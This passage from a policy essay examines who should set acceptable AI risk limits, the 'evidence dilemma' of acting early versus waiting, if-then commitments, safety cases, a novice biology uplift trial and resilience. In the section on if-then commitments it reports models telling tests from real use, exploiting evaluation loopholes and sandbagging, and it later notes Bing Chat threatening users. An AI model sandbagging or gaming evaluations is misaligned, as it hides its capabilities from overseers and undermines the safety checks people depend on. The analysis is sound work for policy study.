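Current practice is closer to the option respondents liked least. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025, and describe most risk management initiatives as voluntary. Under a voluntary framework, the company sets the threshold, tests its model and decides whether the model has crossed it.

Companies sometimes decide against their own interests. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They did this even though the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

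Even a careful company can misjudge its model. The International AI Safety Report says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An outsider who thinks a company's risk threshold is wrong can only try to persuade the company to change it.

Some lawmakers have begun to make parts of this practice legally required. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Both laws also require them to report serious safety incidents. Publication lets outsiders compare companies' limits and notice when a company loosens its own. But a duty to publish does not itself set the limits, and a company with a high risk tolerance can comply by disclosing that tolerance.

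Schuett and colleagues note that thresholds are central to both the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Act uses its compute threshold to identify general-purpose AI models with systemic risks, but the threshold doesn't set how many deaths or how much damage would be acceptable. The CNSC's limit on large releases, by contrast, caps how often a specified harm may occur.

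### Should developers set the limits?

Developers' knowledge is the best argument for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. They have tested their models more thoroughly than anyone else, and they employ many of the researchers who work on AI safety. An outsider might set a limit that no test can check, or one that blocks a harmless model.

This knowledge is needed to estimate a risk, but it gives a company no special insight into how much risk other people should bear. In nuclear regulation, the operator estimates the risk and the regulator sets the limit. This separation works only if somebody outside the company can check the estimate. The Interim Report says that the regulator or another third party also needs the expertise to evaluate safety cases, in which a developer argues that its system is acceptably safe. Without such people, a public limit would change little, because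 a developer could meet it by choosing favourable assumptions. In the survey, respondents preferred accredited third parties for this job (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

Developers can also act faster than legislatures. The Interim Report warns that a regulatory fix for general-purpose AI might be outdated by the time it takes effect. A company can revise its framework within weeks of an unexpected test result, while a legislature may need years.

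A limit on harm can outlast a rule about a particular test or amount of computation, which goes out of date quickly. The American nuclear safety goals have stayed the same since 1986, even though reactor designs have changed and the Commission's staff have replaced some of the technical measures they use to check whether plants meet the goals. AI regulators could likewise keep a limit on expected deaths and change the tests used to check it every few months. But they would first have to agree on the limit. That took the American regulator seven years from its advisers' first recommendation in 1979, and nuclear technology was changing much more slowly than AI. The speed of AI development is therefore a good reason for companies to set provisional limits in the meantime, although the experts in the survey disliked even that.

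Competition is a reason not to rely on companies' own limits for long. A developer with a strict limit may have to delay a release while a rival with a looser one wins customers. This pressures every developer to loosen its limit, including those that would prefer to be careful. As defenders of self-regulation can point out, the prospect of being ruined by a disaster gives companies some reason to be careful, and the extra safeguards of 2025 are some evidence that they restrain themselves. But a company can lose no more than it owns, while a pandemic could do far more damage to everyone else, so even a company that weighs its own losses carefully will tend to accept too much risk. A common limit would remove the disadvantage of being careful among companies that have to obey it, but not against competitors in countries without one.

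The conflict of interest would exist even without competitors, because a company that wants to sell a model also judges whether it is safe enough to sell. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest rating of the 98 in the survey (1.54). Respondents also agreed that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

Public bodies have this problem too. Several participants in the consultation by Schuett and colleagues wanted a broad range of people involved to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The nuclear industry tried to influence its own limits. In a 2009 white paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute opposed stricter risk measures for new reactors, arguing that they would penalise plants for being safer and would confuse the public wherever an old and a new reactor shared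 a site. It could also point out that the Commission had rejected a stricter target for core damage in new designs in 1990. The industry had to give its reasons to a public body in writing, whereas a developer that sets its own risk tolerance can settle the same question in an internal meeting. Anyone who suspects that the nuclear industry got its way too easily can still read its reasons and object.

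## The evidence dilemma: acting early or waiting for proof

A regulator or company that has set a risk limit must still decide what to do when nobody can tell whether a system exceeds it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming AI advances before much scientific evidence exists, and they can make mistakes either by acting early or by waiting for proof.

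### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from how quickly risks can emerge. Bengio's example is students using general-purpose AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more useful it is to prepare. The example is good evidence that risks can emerge quickly but weaker evidence about severe harm, since schools could still change their exams afterwards.

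Evidence comes slowly. While it is incomplete, decision-makers can't know whether a risk will emerge, or even whether it already has. Part of the delay is due to an information gap between companies and everyone else, so a government that waits for evidence is partly waiting for companies to supply it. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how a model performed in internal tests. They often share little of this, especially before a wide release, and give commercial and safety reasons. Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 Report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside researchers can't easily build one to check a developer's claims.

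Measures adopted on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities suddenly leap. The claim that mitigation could become impossible is the boldest of these, and open-weight models probably illustrate it best, since nobody can recall them if evidence of danger emerges after their release.

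OpenAI's o3 illustrated the argument before the 2025 Report was published. Early results, announced after the text was final, showed o3 outperforming every previous model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming and reasoning. One result was a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio wrote in his note that no information existed to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3. The results added much to the evidence about capabilities but little to the evidence about harm. This example fits the dilemma only in part, because higher test scores don't necessarily mean greater risk.

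### What changed in 2026

The 2026 Report keeps the argument but changes how it describes the risks of acting early and of waiting. It says an early measure might be ineffective or "even harmful", where the 2025 Report said "ineffective or unnecessary", and its executive summary warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. Bengio and colleagues write that waiting could leave society vulnerable, but their statements of the dilemma no longer mention that waiting could make mitigation impossible. Both changes make waiting look somewhat better than in 2025. The worry about entrenchment is reasonable, because a rule is hard to change once agencies and companies have organised their work around it.

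The dilemma resembles one that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, society depends on the technology and changing it is expensive. Collingridge's problem arises because the technology becomes entrenched, but the evidence dilemma can arise without this if the harm comes before the proof. The 2026 Report does warn about entrenchment, but its concern is that early measures could become entrenched, rather than the technology.

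The precautionary principle tends to favour acting early, whereas the evidence dilemma only describes the choice between acting early and waiting for proof. That suits a report that recommends no policy, but it means a government can't decide what to do from the dilemma alone.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 5% probability that a new kind of AI misuse will cause 1,000 units of damage unless somebody prevents it. A measure that costs 10 units would prevent it completely. A government can pay for the measure now or wait for evidence and pay then, but there is a 30% chance that a real danger does its damage before the evidence arrives. The expected cost of waiting is

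5% × (30% × 1,000 + 70% × 10) = 15.35.

Acting now costs 10, which is less than the expected cost of waiting, so the government should act. But if the chance that the damage comes first is only 10%, waiting costs 5.45 and is the better choice. Acting now becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 19%.

This assumes that the early measure works. Suppose a measure designed now, with little evidence, prevents only half of the damage, while one designed later would prevent all of it. If the government can't improve the early measure later, the expected cost of acting now is 10 + 5% × 500 = 35. If it can complete the measure for another 10 units once there is more evidence, acting now costs much less.

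| Choice | Expected cost if damage has a 10% chance of coming first | Expected cost if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for evidence | 5.45 | 15.35 |
| Act now with a fully effective measure | 10 | 10 |
| Act now with a half-effective measure and improve it later | 12.95 | 17.85 |
| Act now with a half-effective measure that nobody can improve | 35 | 35 |

With a half-effective measure, waiting is the better choice in both columns. But acting becomes better once the chance of early damage exceeds 40% if the government can improve the measure, or about 70% if it can't. This difference makes the 2026 wording about entrenchment important, and it gives governments a reason to prefer early measures that they can easily revise.

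### If-then commitments and safety cases

Bengio describes two arrangements that may reduce the dilemma. The first is an if-then commitment, in which a developer decides how it will respond before the evidence arrives. For example, it might promise to strengthen security, control access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons. The developer avoids the expense of these safeguards until there is a reason for them, and no one has to negotiate them in a hurry. The commitment shortens the time between evidence and response, but it doesn't make the evidence come sooner.

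It also works only if tests detect the capability, because otherwise the promised safeguards never take effect. Bengio and colleagues found that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In experiments, some models performed worse under evaluation than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, but its developer can no longer be confident that a low score means low capability.

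Ordinary weaknesses in testing have the same effect. Outside testers have reportedly added software around some models and gotten stronger hacking performance than pre-release tests had measured. If-then commitments also cover only the dangers someone thought to list. A study cited in the 2026 Report found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Gaps in the evidence count against release. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its developer has to explain why good behaviour in tests should carry over to real use. This is an advantage over an if-then commitment, under which the developer may not have to do anything more once the model passes a test.

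The developer may have no good explanation. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Failing to find flaws doesn't show that the risk is low either, since testers often miss them, particularly when they have limited access or resources. A strict reviewer might therefore approve no advanced system, while a lenient one would accept arguments with known gaps. A safety case also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, so someone else has to decide that.

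### The biological safeguards of 2025

In 2025, some AI companies added safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3, although its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence when it activated its safeguards for "High" capability for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early-warning alert. Typical measures included filters on users' requests and the models' answers.

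These companies had if-then commitments, but they acted before establishing that the "if" condition had been met. In effect, they required evidence that a model was below the threshold before releasing it without the safeguards, which is closer to how a safety case works. Their evidence was mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also cite a trial in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless stand-ins for steps towards a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found small effects or none.

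Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then reported a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

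Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

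The trial had less statistical power than its designers had intended. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

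The trial bears directly on the companies' decision for at least one of the models concerned, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day. The results make it less likely that such models help an average novice very much. The upper end of the estimate is below the threefold increase assumed in the risk thresholds section's invented example of a biological attack. But a doubling is still possible, and a company worried about weapons has to consider unusually persistent and skilful users as well as average ones. The trial therefore weakens the case for the safeguards without showing that they were a mistake. The safeguards were also fairly easy to reverse, although filters can get in the way of legitimate biology.

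The timing supports the premise that evidence lags. The trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while participants were still in the lab. A company that waited for this evidence before acting would have released several models before learning how much the first one helped novices.

### Policies that produce evidence

If evidence comes too slowly, governments can try to speed it up. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban but is a reason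 to introduce the label sooner. They list 15 goals for AI policy, including registration of advanced systems, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Casper and colleagues also doubt that waiting will produce the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Some harms are harder to measure, so a policy that relies on existing evidence will neglect them. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues caution that the people who ask for more evidence about AI are a diverse group, and this history doesn't show that all of them are stalling.

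Casper and colleagues criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The article also calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues object that it doesn't say how regulators should bring these about. Both sides want more evidence, and they differ mainly over how far the law should compel companies to produce it.

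Mandatory rules burden developers, but Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones and that leading developers have already promised many of the same practices. This is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which take time and skilled people. Another objection is that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which they consider a proper use of evidence.

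In the worked example, suppose that reporting rules cost 1 unit and bring the evidence forward, cutting the chance that damage comes first from 30% to 10%. The total expected cost is then 6.45, compared with 10 for acting at once and 15.35 for simply waiting. But if the rules lower the chance only to 25%, the total is about 13.9 and acting at once remains better. Policies that produce evidence can thus remove the dilemma if the evidence comes quickly enough. That is least likely where research is slow or dangerous. Testing real biological weapons may break the law or a treaty, and even an eight-week trial with harmless tasks left wide uncertainty.

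California took up the evidence dilemma after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from AI, in 2024. He insisted on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" and convened a group of experts. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, used the dilemma to support recommendations for more disclosure by developers, third-party assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms. SB 53 later made some of these recommendations law. The recommendations follow from the dilemma only if one judges that the information is worth the burden on companies of providing it. The California experts made that judgment themselves, whereas the International AI Safety Report leaves it to governments.

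### Unequal errors and the case for resilience

In the worked example, the early measure is unnecessary 95% of the time. It can still be the right choice, because a needless measure wastes 10 units, far less than the 1,000 lost when a danger is missed. A long run without accidents is also weak evidence of safety when failures are rare and severe. Casper and colleagues recall that nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before it exploded.

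Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from many past accidents, but there is no comparable record or precise model for catastrophes caused by AI. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. The worked example is sensitive to such differences. With a 30% chance that damage comes before evidence, the expected loss from waiting is 15.35 if the danger has a probability of 5%, but only 3.07 if the probability is 1%. The better choice switches from waiting to acting early at about 3.3%, and nobody could show whether the true probability is above or below that figure.

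The harm from acting is uncertain too. Restrictions on who may build powerful AI could concentrate the market, so that many services depend on one model and share its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So a figure of 10 may understate the harm of acting needlessly. These are good arguments against bans and licences, but not against transparency rules, which Narayanan and Kapoor support. A government that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to choose, and if it waits, it is in effect betting that the danger is small or slow.

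Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. Their sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months, so restrictions can't keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long. They want governments to improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials, and help hospitals and schools find their security flaws instead. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. A survey in the 2026 Report partly supports their argument. It found that only 3% of 375 specialised AI tools for biology had any safeguards, so filters on the leading chatbots leave many other tools unprotected.

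In the worked example, preparations that halve the damage would lower the cost of waiting from 15.35 to 7.85, excluding the cost of the preparations. The answer then depends less on the disputed probability, because the preparations bring some benefit even if the AI danger never appears. But resilience is also a way of acting early, since a hospital has to fix its systems before an attack, and it helps less against harm nobody could recover from. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate.

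Resilience also takes time to build. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse doesn't depend on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. But hospitals, power companies and government agencies do, so attackers may benefit from a new model sooner than defenders. Delaying release by a few months could then be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think well-designed testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare.
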